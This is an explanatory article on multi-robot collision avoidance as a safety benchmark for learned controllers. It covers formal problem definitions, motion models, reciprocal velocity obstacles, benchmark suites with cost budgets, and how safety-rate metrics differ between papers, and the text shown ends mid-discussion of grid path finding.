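# Collision avoidance among robots and static obstacles as a safety test for learned multi-robot control

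## What is the task, and what must each robot do?

Multi-robot collision avoidance is the problem of moving several robots through a shared space to their goals without hitting one another or anything else. Researchers use it to test the safety of robot controllers trained with machine learning. A typical test places eight small round robots and eight fixed obstacles in a square forty robot-widths across. Each robot has a goal somewhere in the square and can sense only what is within five robot-widths. No central computer directs them. The robots start at the same time, and the tester counts how many reach their goals and how many hit something on the way.

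Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a controller in this setting in *GCBF+*, and their formulation is a convenient reference point. There are many similar tests but no single official benchmark. Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik (2025) observe in *CAMAR* that most studies of multi-robot navigation use their own environments and tasks. The software also varies. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare eight lightweight simulators in *IR-SIM*. Some allow only circular robots, some allow only boxes, and two simulate no sensors.

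The scenes differ just as much. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) puts robots of radius 0.15 m in a 10 m square with two or four round obstacles. In one of its layouts, the robots start on a circle with their goals directly opposite, so every path runs through the middle. *Geometric Pareto Control* (2026) has up to five robots and fifteen obstacles, either static or moving. *IDEA* (2026) uses four layouts of rising difficulty: random goals in an empty space, a dense field of obstacles to cross, a gate that admits one robot at a time, and a maze. Percentages from different tests are therefore hard to compare without knowing the settings.

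### The formal problem

Zhang and colleagues call each robot an agent and draw a circle of radius r around its body. For every agent i, at position pᵢ, they ask for a policy that meets three conditions:

- **Obstacles.** Every obstacle point that the agent's range sensor detects stays more than r from pᵢ, at all times.
- **Other agents.** ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ > 2r for every other agent j, at all times.
- **Goal.** The agent eventually reaches its goal position.

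The range sensor is a simulated LiDAR, which sends out evenly spaced rays and returns the point where each ray meets an obstacle. The minimum distance between agents is 2r because each agent has a circle of radius r, and two such circles touch when their centres are 2r apart. The third condition requires only that the smallest distance between agent and goal over the whole run be zero, so an agent that passes over its goal and drifts away still satisfies it.

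*Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the first two conditions safety properties (something bad never happens) and the third a liveness property (something good eventually happens). The task needs both, since robots that never move never collide, and most of the difficulty is in achieving both at once. A nominal controller steers toward the goal and ignores collisions. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), only 32% of agents using one avoided collisions in a scene called LidarSpread. Adding a protective layer that corrected unsafe commands raised that figure to 98%, but only 49% of agents both stayed safe and reached their goals. The others often got stuck or took poor routes.

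Zhang and colleagues set r to 0.05 and the sensing radius to 0.5, in a training square of side 4. One test run, or episode, lasts 4,096 time steps, which is about two minutes at their usual step of 0.03 if the unit is seconds. The simulator draws starts and goals uniformly at random. Agents that collide pass through each other and carry on, so the collision affects only the score. In the simulator of Pshenitsyn and colleagues, overlapping bodies push each other apart, so a collision also knocks an agent off course.

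The formal problem assumes that each robot's sensing radius is large enough that, when an obstacle first comes into range, the robot can still avoid it with a command within its input limits (its largest acceleration, thrust or turning rate). If a robot moves too fast for its sensing radius, no policy can solve the problem.

### What an agent observes and what it commands

An agent's state is the list of numbers that describes its motion at one instant. The state of a robot that accelerates and brakes on a flat floor has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. At each time step, the controller sends the robot a command, which here is an acceleration along each of the two axes. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into that command.

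Each agent observes much less than the state of the whole team. It has its own state, its own goal, the relative positions and velocities of other agents within the sensing radius, and the LiDAR points on nearby obstacles. In the training square of Zhang and colleagues, the sensing circle covers about a twentieth of the area, so when eight agents are placed at random, any given agent will probably start with no other agent in range. An agent cannot plan around others it has not yet detected, so it has to react to them within the sensing radius of half a unit.

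The number of neighbours in range also changes over time, which is a problem for a neural network that expects a fixed-length input. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) passes each neighbour's data through the same small network and keeps only the largest value of each output feature, so the length of the result doesn't depend on the number or order of neighbours. Zhang and colleagues instead treat agents and LiDAR points as nodes of a graph and take a weighted sum over the neighbours, with learned weights. With either method, a larger team can use more copies of the same network.

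This arrangement, in which each agent chooses its own commands from local information, is called distributed control. The main argument for it is that it scales to large teams. Eight agents form 28 pairs that could collide, while 1,024 agents form 523,776. Gadipudi and colleagues timed a central program that corrects all of a team's commands at once. For twenty agents it took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, not including the time to gather every agent's state. Their local policy took 0.6 milliseconds per agent regardless of team size. Garg and colleagues reserve "distributed" for agents that also communicate and call silent ones "decentralized", but they note that researchers have no consensus on this and often use the two words interchangeably.

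### What "learned" means here

In a learned controller, the policy is a neural network. A training algorithm sets its parameters from simulated experience, instead of an engineer writing the avoidance rule by hand. Zhang and colleagues add the network's output to the command of a standard nominal controller that steers the robot toward the goal, so the network has to learn only the correction. Training took about three hours on one desktop graphics card, and the finished policy fits in 1.5 megabytes on each robot.

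Many of the controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. The agents act in a simulator, which returns a number called the reward after each step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. Qin and colleagues, for example, scored agents by giving 10 points for reaching the goal and subtracting 1 for each entry into the danger zone. Agents collide while they are learning, and Gadipudi and colleagues point out that collisions can damage real hardware, which is a strong reason to train in simulation or behind some protective layer. Controllers can also be trained without reinforcement learning. Qin and colleagues knew the robots' equations of motion, so they could calculate directly how a small change in the network would alter a measure of unsafe behaviour, and correct the network accordingly. Two of the reinforcement-learning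 methods in their comparison, MADDPG and PIC, worked without those equations and needed about a thousand times as much data.

Both routes commonly rely on centralized training with distributed execution. During training, the algorithm may use the positions, velocities and commands of every agent, because the simulator has them all. At run time, each agent has only its local observation. Gadipudi and colleagues train with a central safety filter and networks that estimate future reward, both of which use the joint state, and discard them before deployment. Zhang and colleagues explain that their policy does not need its neighbours' commands at run time because those neighbours ran the same policy during training. The safety condition therefore depends on the other agents following that policy at run time too.

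### How the robots move

The same scene can be easy or hard depending on the motion model, the equations that describe how a command changes the state. Zhang and colleagues use five models, listed here in rough order of difficulty.

| Motion model | State | Command | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | position | velocity | nothing: the robot can stop or reverse at once |
| Double integrator | position, velocity | acceleration | momentum: the robot has to brake |
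| Dubins car | position, heading, speed | turning rate, acceleration | steering: the robot cannot move sideways |
| Linear drone | 3D position and velocity | one input per axis | a third dimension, and a lag before velocity follows the command |
| Crazyflie quadrotor | 12 numbers, including tilt and spin | thrust of four motors | the robot must tilt in order to move sideways |

The single integrator in the first row is in danger only when it is about to touch something, whereas the double integrator in the second can be well clear of an obstacle and already bound to hit it. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a. With the limits that Gadipudi and colleagues set, 2 m/s and 6 m/s² along each axis, this distance is 0.33 m, more than twice the robot's radius, and two robots that meet head-on need twice as much between them. Zhang and colleagues account for braking distance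 in training by simulating forward and labeling a situation as safe only if no collision follows. One step is enough for the single integrator, but they simulate 32 steps for each of the other models.

Wheeled laboratory robots usually fall between these rows. A differential-drive robot, such as the TurtleBot3 that *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026) simulates, steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds and cannot slide sideways. In Pshenitsyn and colleagues' simplified model, its speed changes instantly, so it needs no braking distance.

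The Crazyflie is a real quadrotor that weighs about 30 grams. Its equations are nonlinear because the effect of a given thrust depends on how the craft is tilted. Even in simulation, the learned policy outputs only a target velocity and a rate of turn, and a conventional controller computes the thrust. Zhang and colleagues found that every method they tested had lower success rates on the Dubins car and the Crazyflie than on the three linear models. They tested the Dubins car in a square twice as wide as the one for the single and double integrators, so crowding does not explain its lower success rates.

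### Continuous motion and path finding on a grid

Multi-agent path finding is a closely related task in computer science. The world is a graph, often a grid of cells, and at each time step an agent either waits or moves to a neighbouring cell. Two agents collide if they occupy the same cell at the same time step or swap cells along the same edge. The solver usually has the complete map and computes every agent's path in advance. The goal is to minimise either the total or the longest travel time. Finding the best solution is computationally hard (NP-hard), but fast approximate solvers exist. The main application is automated warehouses.

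Path finding on a grid leaves out most of what the motion models add, since an agent on a grid has no momentum and can always stop within one tick. Zhang and colleagues set the approach aside for that reason, and because the computation it needs grows too quickly for large teams. Path finding also returns a plan for one map, whereas the continuous task requires a policy that reacts to whatever comes into range. Pshenitsyn and colleagues, however, extended path finding to continuous space. In some of their experiments, a classical planner draws a route through the obstacles, and a learned policy follows it and deals with the other agents.

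### How a robotics problem became a test of safe learning

Roboticists had worked on collision avoidance for years before learned controllers arrived. Qin and colleagues trace one line of work to 2008, when van den Berg, Lin and Manocha avoided collisions by restricting each robot's velocity. This approach at first suited only robots that could move freely in any direction. A second line, from 2015 to 2017, used control barrier functions, which define a safe region of states and limit how fast a robot may approach its edge. Researchers began using reinforcement learning around 2017 and 2018. It handled more complicated behaviour, but most of that work offered no proof of safety.

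The 2021 paper by Qin and colleagues combined these lines of work. It defined the task in the form that later work kept, in which agents must avoid both static obstacles and each other on the way to their goals, and it trained the policy and the barrier function together. Two of the ground-robot tasks came from a general test suite for multi-agent reinforcement learning and a third from a 2014 robotics paper, and the team added drones in a maze and a tunnel. Later work also adopted the protocol of training with eight agents, testing with up to 1,024, and reporting safety as a main result next to task performance. An earlier, hand-designed barrier method would have needed more than 70 hours to simulate one run with 32 drones, while the 2021 method took about 200 seconds.

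The team enlarged the arena as it added agents, which kept the density about the same and made the jump from 8 to 1,024 agents less severe than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues made the test harder in 2024. In their main experiments without obstacles, they kept the area fixed while increasing the number of agents from 8 to 1,024, which multiplied the density by 128. They also accounted for input limits in training and used LiDAR points to represent obstacles.

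Other researchers have since adopted their simulated environments. Guo and colleagues treat four flat scenes and two drone scenes from this line of work as established "Lidar benchmarks" for comparing methods. However, they trained with three agents and tested with at most 21, whereas Zhang and colleagues had trained with eight.

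## Why test with both other robots and fixed obstacles?

When two robots in a team approach each other, each can do part of the braking or turning, because both run controllers. A fixed obstacle can't move, so the robot has to do all of it. If the test included only robots, a controller could score well by relying on the others to move. Testing with only obstacles would not show whether robots can share the braking and turning.

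Suppose two robots with a 1 m gap between them move toward each other at 1 m/s each. If both brake at 1 m/s², each stops in v²/2a = 0.5 m, and they come to rest just as they would touch, so this is the minimum deceleration each needs to prevent a collision. Now suppose a single robot moves at 2 m/s toward a wall 1 m away. The gap and closing speed are the same, but this robot needs to brake at 2 m/s² to stop in time. If it treats the wall as another robot that will also brake, and so brakes at only 1 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop and hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

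The opposite mistake, treating another robot as a wall, is safer but wasteful. If both robots do this and brake at 2 m/s², each stops in 0.25 m and half a metre of free space remains between them. In a crowded room, robots that always leave this much space take longer routes and avoid gaps they could have used.

### Velocity obstacles and the sharing of avoidance

The early methods that restricted each robot's velocity started from the velocity obstacle, the set of all velocities that would lead a robot into a collision. They later added explicit rules for how robots share responsibility for avoiding collisions. Researchers published the velocity obstacle several times under different names between 1989 and 2009, and ships' navigators had used the same construction since at least 1903.

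Take two round robots, A and B, of radius 0.25 m. Their centres are 2 m apart and each moves at 1 m/s toward the other. A can find a safe velocity in four steps:

1. Shrink A to a point and enlarge B to a disc of radius 0.5 m, the sum of the two radii. A collision now means that the point enters the disc.
2. Subtract B's velocity from A's. The relative velocity is 2 m/s, straight at B. If neither robot changes course, they will collide whenever this relative velocity points into the disc. The directions that do so form a cone that extends arcsin(0.5/2), or about 14.5°, to either side of the line between the robots.
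3. Shift the cone by B's velocity. It now contains every velocity of A that would cause a collision at some moment, provided that B keeps its own velocity.
4. Choose a velocity outside the cone, as close as possible to the one that A would prefer for reaching its goal. The smallest change that works is 2 × sin 14.5° = 0.5 m/s, and it points almost directly sideways.

The assumption in step 3 is correct for a pillar, whose velocity is always zero, but wrong for a robot that is doing the same calculation. Both robots then swerve by the full 0.5 m/s, which is twice what they need. At the next step, each calculates that its original velocity is now safe because the other has moved aside, so both return to their original velocities and are on a collision course again. The pair can oscillate like this for some time.

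The reciprocal velocity obstacle (RVO), a 2008 method by van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, removes the oscillation. Each robot chooses the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside the cone, so it makes half of the change, here 0.25 m/s. This works only if the robots pass on the same side. If A and B both swerve north, their relative velocity stays the same and they still collide.

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which van den Berg and Manocha published with Guy and Lin in 2011, settles the choice of side. Both robots calculate the same smallest change u to their relative velocity that prevents a collision within a set time. A then takes at least half of u, and B takes at least half in the opposite direction. If n is the direction of u, A may use any velocity v for which

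(v − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0.

This condition restricts A to a half-plane of possible velocities. A has one such half-plane for each neighbour, and it picks the velocity in their overlap that is closest to its preferred velocity. A computer can find this velocity very quickly.

For fixed obstacles, ORCA has the robot make the full velocity change u instead of half. When the scene is so crowded that no velocity satisfies every condition, ORCA relaxes the conditions for other robots but never those for obstacles. This matters for the same reason as in the braking example. If A approached a pillar of B's size at 2 m/s from the same distance, it would again need a sideways change of 0.5 m/s, and a robot that made only half of that change would hit the pillar.

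Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this family can handle large teams with safety guarantees under mild assumptions, but object that current versions assume single or double integrator dynamics, which leaves out many real robots. A learned controller can cover more kinds of robot, but it has no built-in rule that two robots split the work of avoiding each other equally, so it has to learn how to divide that work in training.

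### What happens when a controller cannot tell the hazards apart

Qin and colleagues describe the safety condition in their 2021 method as a contract among agents, under which the whole team stays safe if every agent keeps to the same condition. Their formal definition of safety uses an agent's distance to the other agents it observes and has no separate term for obstacles. A wall can enter the condition only as another neighbour, but it cannot move to help avoid a collision as an agent can.

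In *GCBF+*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the 2021 method can make both mistakes from the braking example because it cannot distinguish controlled agents from obstacles. If it treats every neighbour as an obstacle, the agents become too cautious, and if it treats obstacles as cooperative agents, the agents collide with them.

Their remedy is to label everything an agent observes as an agent, a goal or a point where a LiDAR ray hit an obstacle. The rest of the description is made up of relative quantities, such as relative position and, for robots with momentum, relative velocity. In the braking example, the oncoming robot and the wall are both 1 m ahead and closing at 2 m/s. Without the label, the network would have to use other clues, such as its robot's own speed, to infer how much of the braking that robot must do.

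The argument is sound but limited. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much the missing label worsens results. The 2021 method is not among the baselines they list, and their own method also differs from earlier ones in its training loss and its treatment of input limits. A label also only identifies a teammate and doesn't guarantee that the teammate will do its half of the avoiding.

### How the two hazards combine

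Obstacles limit the room robots have to avoid one another. Suppose a wall runs along the side A should swerve toward to avoid B. A can't move sideways, and its half-plane in ORCA then leaves only forward speeds of zero or below, so A has to stop. B can still swerve and pass if it has room on its own side. If walls keep both robots from swerving, both stop. This deadlock is safe but leaves the task unfinished.

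Two robots of radius r can pass side by side only where the free width is at least 4r, which is 1 m for A and B. In a corridor 0.9 m wide, they can't pass however they split the swerving, so one has to back out or wait at the entrance until the other has come through. This need to take turns doesn't arise for two robots in an open field or for one robot in a corridor.

A robot that has reached its goal has features of both a moving robot and a fixed obstacle. Zhang and colleagues require goals to be far enough apart that robots don't collide there, but this doesn't ensure that other robots can get past. A robot whose goal lies in a doorway will park there. It is then as still as a wall, but it runs the same policy as the other robots and could move aside. Its nominal controller pulls it back to its goal, while its learned avoidance may push it out of the way. If an approaching robot's policy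 relies on the parked robot to do half of the avoiding, the parked robot may not do its share. Other robots can drive around it in open space, so the problem arises mainly when obstacles block the other routes.

### Why researchers choose this task

A violation is easy to define as an overlap between two bodies, and anyone with a record of the positions can check for one. The test is also easy to enlarge, because adding a robot or a fixed obstacle changes none of the rules. Zhang and colleagues trained with 8 obstacles and tested with up to 128.

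The task also suits a strict safety standard. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, which presents the training method Def-MARL, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) define safety as zero violation, arguing that real robots always require it. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* why a limit on the average is weaker. If C measures how far a policy is from meeting a safety condition, with positive values for violations, then requiring the expected value of C to be at most zero lets a large margin in some states offset a violation in others. They therefore replace C with max{0, C}, which is never negative, so its average can be zero only if violations have probability zero.

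Another reason is that one agent's safety depends on what the others do. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Either car could cross safely alone, and the danger arises only because both cross. This kind of failure can't occur in a test with a single robot.

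Finally, safety conflicts with reaching the goal quickly. The straight line to the goal often runs through an obstacle or across another robot's path, so a policy can usually save time by accepting risk. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, found the same conflict in single-robot tasks where the robot earns more reward by running faster but must stay under a speed limit. Adding a safety constraint to a standard learning algorithm cut the safety cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. Multi-robot collision avoidance differs in that the robots are hazards to one another and no collisions are tolerated.

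### Suites that allow a safety budget

Other popular test suites for safe multi-agent learning differ on both points. Gu and colleagues released two of them, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, which add safety rules to existing robot simulators. The simulator returns a cost whenever an agent does something unsafe, and each agent i must keep its expected total below a limit:

E[Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(t)] ≤ cᵢ.

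Here Cᵢ(t) is the cost at step t, γ is a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less, and cᵢ is the limit on the total discounted cost. The website for a later version of the work, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, adds a third suite, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, and lists the rules for several tasks.

| Task | What the agents control | What the safety rule penalises or restricts |
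|---|---|---|
| Ant | joints of one four-legged robot in a 10 m corridor | coming within 1.8 m of a wall, or toppling over |
| HalfCheetah | joints of one running robot | coming within 9 m of a moving bomb |
| TwoArmPegInHole | joints of two robot arms | bringing the peg too close to marked areas around the hole |
| ShadowHandOver | two robot hands that pass an object | the range of motion of one finger |

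In the Ant task, the agents are parts of a single body. They must coordinate closely to walk, but they are not separate robots that might collide. The hazard is a wall, and there is no other robot to help avoid it.

Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium has a similar gap. Its single-robot tasks include pillars, fragile vases and moving objects, but its multi-agent robots are again single bodies with several controllers, and the multi-agent results cover only tasks with a speed limit. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the suite doesn't cover every form of constraint and that its results may not transfer well to complex real applications.

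A budget also changes what counts as a safe policy. Ji and colleagues use a cost limit of 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy meets that limit with 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or with 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Training can push a policy to use the budget. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) tracks a method's cost on two versions of the Ant task, also with a limit of 25. The mean cost was zero after 100,000 steps of experience, then rose as the policy traded unused budget for reward. In one version it temporarily overshot the limit. The rise is expected for this type of method, as the paper notes, because the method gives the policy no incentive to stay below the limit.

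MAPPO-Lagrangian, one of the methods from Gu and colleagues, stayed within the cost limit on all seven multi-agent tasks for which Ji and colleagues list results, usually by a wide margin. It would have passed at most three of the seven if no cost were allowed. A nonzero limit can be reasonable where cost marks a warning zone, such as the 1.8 m strip beside a wall, which a robot can enter without touching anything, but it is harder to defend where each unit of cost is a collision.

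Researchers can remove the budget without changing the simulator. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts an episode as a violation if it incurs any safety penalty, and Def-MARL, a zero-violation method, was tested on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo. However, the agents in that simulator are still legs of one robot rather than separate robots, regardless of how violations are scored.

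### Does the task reduce safety to geometry?

Critics can object that keeping bodies apart is a small part of safety. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) distinguishes requirements that belong to one agent from requirements that everyone has to uphold together, such as traffic rules. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, study the shared kind in three simulated tasks:

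- Three robots push a package to a goal past one, two or three round obstacles, and the package must not touch them.
- Four agents travel through two staggered gaps to a common destination without losing radio contact. The team counts as connected if a chain of links, none longer than 3.325 m, joins all four.
- Six districts of a city send traffic through a shared centre, which must never hold more than about 8,786 vehicles.

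In the package task, the package could hit a pillar even if every robot stayed clear of the obstacles and its teammates. The usual test measures only the robots' own distances, so it would miss that collision.

It also makes responsibility harder to assign. In ordinary collision avoidance, we know which two bodies touched. When a package hits a pillar, any of the three robots may have caused it, and the right correction may be for one to push sideways while the other two keep going. Zheng and colleagues illustrate how blaming the robots equally can produce conflicting corrections and leave them deadlocked. Their method calculates how strongly each robot's command at each step affects the worst violation in the episode. If zᵢ is that sensitivity for robot i, the robot gets zᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼ of the blame.

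With one obstacle, the new method delivered the package without contact in 35.6% of runs, compared with 7.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 8.8% for a method that ignored the constraint. With three obstacles, the new method did so in only 3.5% of runs. Its calculation requires a simulator that lets it trace the effect of each command, and Zheng and colleagues have not tried the method on real robots.

These tasks support a narrower objection than the one about geometry, since package clearance and radio range are still distances and only the traffic limit is not. The standard task has no constraint that applies to the whole team rather than to a pair of bodies.

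The best argument for the standard task is that its failures are easy to diagnose. Each collision happens at a known time and place between two known objects, so a tester can look at the moment before it and check whether the robot could still have stopped. Repeating the run without the obstacles, or with the other robot held still, can then show which hazard the policy mishandled. The package task with three obstacles is much harder to interpret. Only 13.1% of runs with the new method reached the goal and only 17.4% avoided contact, so the low combined score might reflect poor pushing, poor avoidance or both.

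This is a good argument for using collision avoidance as an early test. Mistaking a wall for another robot is a basic fault, and it is better to find it before giving the robots a package to carry. But a controller that passes may still let robots drop out of radio range or drag a package into a pillar, since the standard task neither trains nor scores it on avoiding these failures.

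## How is safety scored, and why do scores with the same name differ?

Researchers summarise the collisions in a run in several ways, sometimes under the same name. If 15 of 100 robots hit something during a run, the safety score can be 99.96% if the tester counts time steps, 85% if they count robots, or 0% if they count whole runs.

### The scores on one example

Suppose 100 agents run for 4,096 time steps, the length of an episode in *GCBF+*. Fifteen of them are each in collision for 10 of those steps. Ninety-five agents reach their goals, including 12 of the 15 that collided.

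Let N be the number of agents and T the number of time steps. For agent i, let cᵢ(t) be 1 if the agent is in collision at step t and 0 otherwise. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the agent collides at any step of the episode, and let Gᵢ be 1 if it reaches its goal.

| Score | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time-averaged safety rate | 1 − Σᵢ Σₜ cᵢ(t) / (N·T) | 99.96% |
| Per-agent safety rate | 1 − Σᵢ Cᵢ / N | 85% |
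| Collision-free episode rate | share of episodes in which Cᵢ = 0 for every agent | 0% |
| Reach rate | Σᵢ Gᵢ / N | 95% |
| Success rate per agent | Σᵢ Gᵢ(1 − Cᵢ) / N | 83% |
| Success rate per episode | share of episodes in which every agent arrives without a collision | 0% |
| Collision count | number of separate contacts | at least 8 |
| Minimum clearance | smallest gap between an agent and anything else at any step | below zero |

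The time-averaged rate is so high because only 150 of the run's 409,600 agent-steps (100 agents times 4,096 steps) are collisions. An agent that collides for 10 steps still adds 4,086 collision-free steps to this rate, but it adds nothing to the per-agent rate and makes the whole episode count as a failure in the collision-free episode rate. The time-averaged rate is therefore always at least as high as the per-agent rate, which is at least as high as the collision-free episode rate.

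The safety rate and the reach rate alone don't determine the success rate, because an agent can both collide and fail to arrive. In the example, 15 agents collided and 5 never arrived. The success rate would be 80% if these were 20 different agents, and 85% if all 5 had also collided. Three agents did both, so the success rate is 83%.

The same number of colliding agents can produce different collision counts. A contact involves at most two agents, so 15 colliding agents must have had at least 8 contacts, for example seven between pairs of agents and one between an agent and a pillar. If each of the 15 agents instead touched a pillar ten separate times, for one step each, the count would be 150, but the safety, reach and success rates would not change.

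### Two meanings of "safety rate"

In 2021, Qin and colleagues used the name "safety rate" for the time-averaged score. In *GCBF+*, Zhang and colleagues used the same name for the per-agent score, which they illustrated with the case of 15 colliding agents out of 100. Chuchu Fan is an author of both papers, so a reader could easily assume that their percentages measure the same thing. In their 2025 paper on DGPPO (Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization), Zhang and colleagues kept the per-agent meaning, in which an agent counts as safe only if it stays safe over the entire run.

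No formula converts between the time-averaged and per-agent safety rates. With 100 agents and 4,096 steps, a time-averaged rate of 99.96% means about 150 agent-steps of collision. The per-agent rate is 99% if a single agent spends all 150 steps stuck against a wall, but 0% if those steps are spread over all 100 agents.

The time-averaged rate also depends on the length of the run. Suppose all the collisions in the example happen in the first 1,000 steps, after which the agents sit at their goals. A run that stopped there would score 99.85%. Another 3,096 steps of standing still raise the score to 99.96%, although the agents avoid nothing in that time. A longer run can't raise the per-agent safety rate, because an agent that has collided still counts as having collided.

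Qin and colleagues define a multi-agent system as safe at a given moment only if every agent is safe, which is a stricter standard than their score. With 1,024 agents, a time-averaged safety rate of 99.9% still leaves about one agent in collision on average, so the system as a whole could be unsafe for much of the run.

The time-averaged score is easier to defend if the tester counts closeness rather than contact. Qin and colleagues set the safe distance to the diagonal of a box drawn around the agent. Two square robots facing each other side to side touch only when their centres are one side length apart, which is 71% of the diagonal, so they can be "in collision" for some time without touching. The share of time they spend that close is useful to know. Zhang and colleagues draw a circle around each robot, so a long, thin robot can also fail their test without touching anything.

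Papers can also differ in which agents they count. In one of the 2021 tasks, predators chase prey, and the safety rate covers only the prey.

### What team size does to a score

With the same per-agent safety rate, a larger team is less likely to complete an episode without a collision. If each agent independently has a 99% chance of avoiding collisions throughout an episode, the chance that all N agents do so is 0.99ᴺ. This is 92% for 8 agents, 72% for 32, 8% for 256, and 0.0034% (about 3 episodes in 100,000) for 1,024. For a team of 1,024 to have a 99% chance of an episode without a collision, each agent would need a 99.999% chance.

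This estimate is rough because agents do not collide independently. When two agents hit each other, both count as having collided. If all collisions happened within 512 fixed pairs, and each pair had a 1% chance of colliding, the per-agent safety rate would still be 99%, but the chance of a collision-free episode would be 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%. That is still very low, but it is about 170 times the estimate for independent agents.

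Agents in the same episode also share a layout, so a bad draw of starting positions can put many of them at risk of collision at once, while an easy draw puts none at risk. If every agent collides in 1% of episodes and no agent collides in the rest, the per-agent rate and the collision-free episode rate are both 99%. If about ten agents collide in every episode instead, the per-agent rate is still 99%, but no episode is collision-free. A per-agent rate of 99% is therefore compatible with a collision-free episode rate anywhere from 0% to 99%, so a tester who wants the episode rate has to count collision-free episodes directly.

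The same difficulty affects the success rate. Zhang and colleagues report per-agent success rates above 98% with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles. At 98%, about 20 agents per run would still collide or fail to arrive.

In a very small team, a single collision changes the score a great deal. The main comparison in the DGPPO paper uses three agents, so if two of them touch, the per-agent rate for that episode drops from 100% to 33%. The same contact in a team of 1,024 lowers it to 99.8%. Averaging over many episodes smooths these jumps, but a difference of a few percentage points between papers with different team sizes is still weak evidence of which controller is safer.

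### What the simulator does after a collision

The tester also has to decide what happens when two bodies touch. The example follows the rule in *GCBF+*, where agents pass through each other, so 12 of them could collide and still arrive. If the simulator instead ended the episode at the first contact, it would usually record only one or two colliding agents. The example's per-agent safety rate would rise from 85% to 98% or 99%, even though the agents had behaved the same way up to that point. The reach rate would fall, because agents still on their way would never arrive.

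*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) shows that a policy can reach its goal reliably without being safe. The task is to move the tip of a simulated robot arm to a goal behind two upright pillars. The policy doesn't observe the pillars, but they stay within 15 mm of the same two places in every episode, so it can learn roughly where they are from the penalties it receives. The pillars have no solid body, so the arm can pass through them, with a small penalty for each step inside. As a result, policies reach the goal in nearly 100% of episodes, even when they collide in 80% of them.

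Hao therefore sorts each episode by whether the arm reached the goal in time and whether it hit a pillar. The main score is the share of episodes in which the arm reached the goal and hit nothing. Hao let the arm continue after a collision because, in early trials that ended the episode at first contact, one of the policies being compared collapsed during training and collided every time.

Even this stricter score combines two kinds of failure, collisions and timeouts. Hao compared a reward that penalised the arm for coming within 8 cm of a pillar with one that penalised only contact. With pillars the same size as in training, the two kinds of policy had safe success rates of 94.3% and 92.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The policies trained to keep their distance almost never hit a pillar, and their failures were timeouts. The policies penalised only for contact collided in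 about 6.5% of episodes, which most people would consider worse than timing out if the arm were next to something fragile.

In other simulators, a collision hurts performance for the rest of the run. Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, measured the size of this effect. They trained four simulated wheeled robots to explore a corridor about 20 m long, using only a camera on each robot. They divided the corridor into 22 sectors and counted how many the robots visited in 5,000 steps, or about 28 minutes. In the standard test, a robot that collided could recover and drive on. In another test of the same policies, a robot that collided stopped for good and became an obstacle for the others.

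They did this for two policies, which they named after the optimisation methods that produced them.

| Policy | Sectors visited, with recovery | Sectors visited, without recovery | Time with robots touching, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM (cross-entropy method) | 20.38 | 11.48 | 2.69% |
| CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) | 19.44 | 13.61 | 2.41% |

The CEM policy explored more when robots could recover and less when they could not, so the recovery rule determined which policy ranked first. Díez and Aznar attribute this to the CEM policy's strong tendency to drive forward, which covers ground quickly but leads to more trouble near obstacles.

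A reader could not have predicted the reversal from their collision score, in the last column. The score is the share of the episode during which at least one robot is touching another, excluding contact with walls and columns. For the CEM policy, 2.69% of 28 minutes is about 45 seconds of contact, which could be one long jam or dozens of short bumps. If every contact stops a robot permanently, the number of contacts and how early they happen matter much more than how long they last.

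Whether a collision should end the run depends on the robot. A small drone that clips another may well fall, so a test that lets it keep flying is too lenient. A slow wheeled robot with a bumper can often back up and continue. Readers need to know which rule applied to interpret the reach rate.

### When the simulator prevents collisions

Some simulators don't let collisions happen at all, which matters for one of the largest results in learned multi-robot navigation. In *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*, Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network, MAPF-GPT-DDG, to imitate a central planner for path finding on a grid. Each agent chooses its own moves from a local view of the map. They tested it on an empty grid of 2,048 by 2,048 cells with up to 1,048,576 agents, enough to fill a quarter of the cells. Each agent's goal was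 at most 64 cells away. All agents reached their goals when there were half a million of them, and 99.9% did when there were a million.

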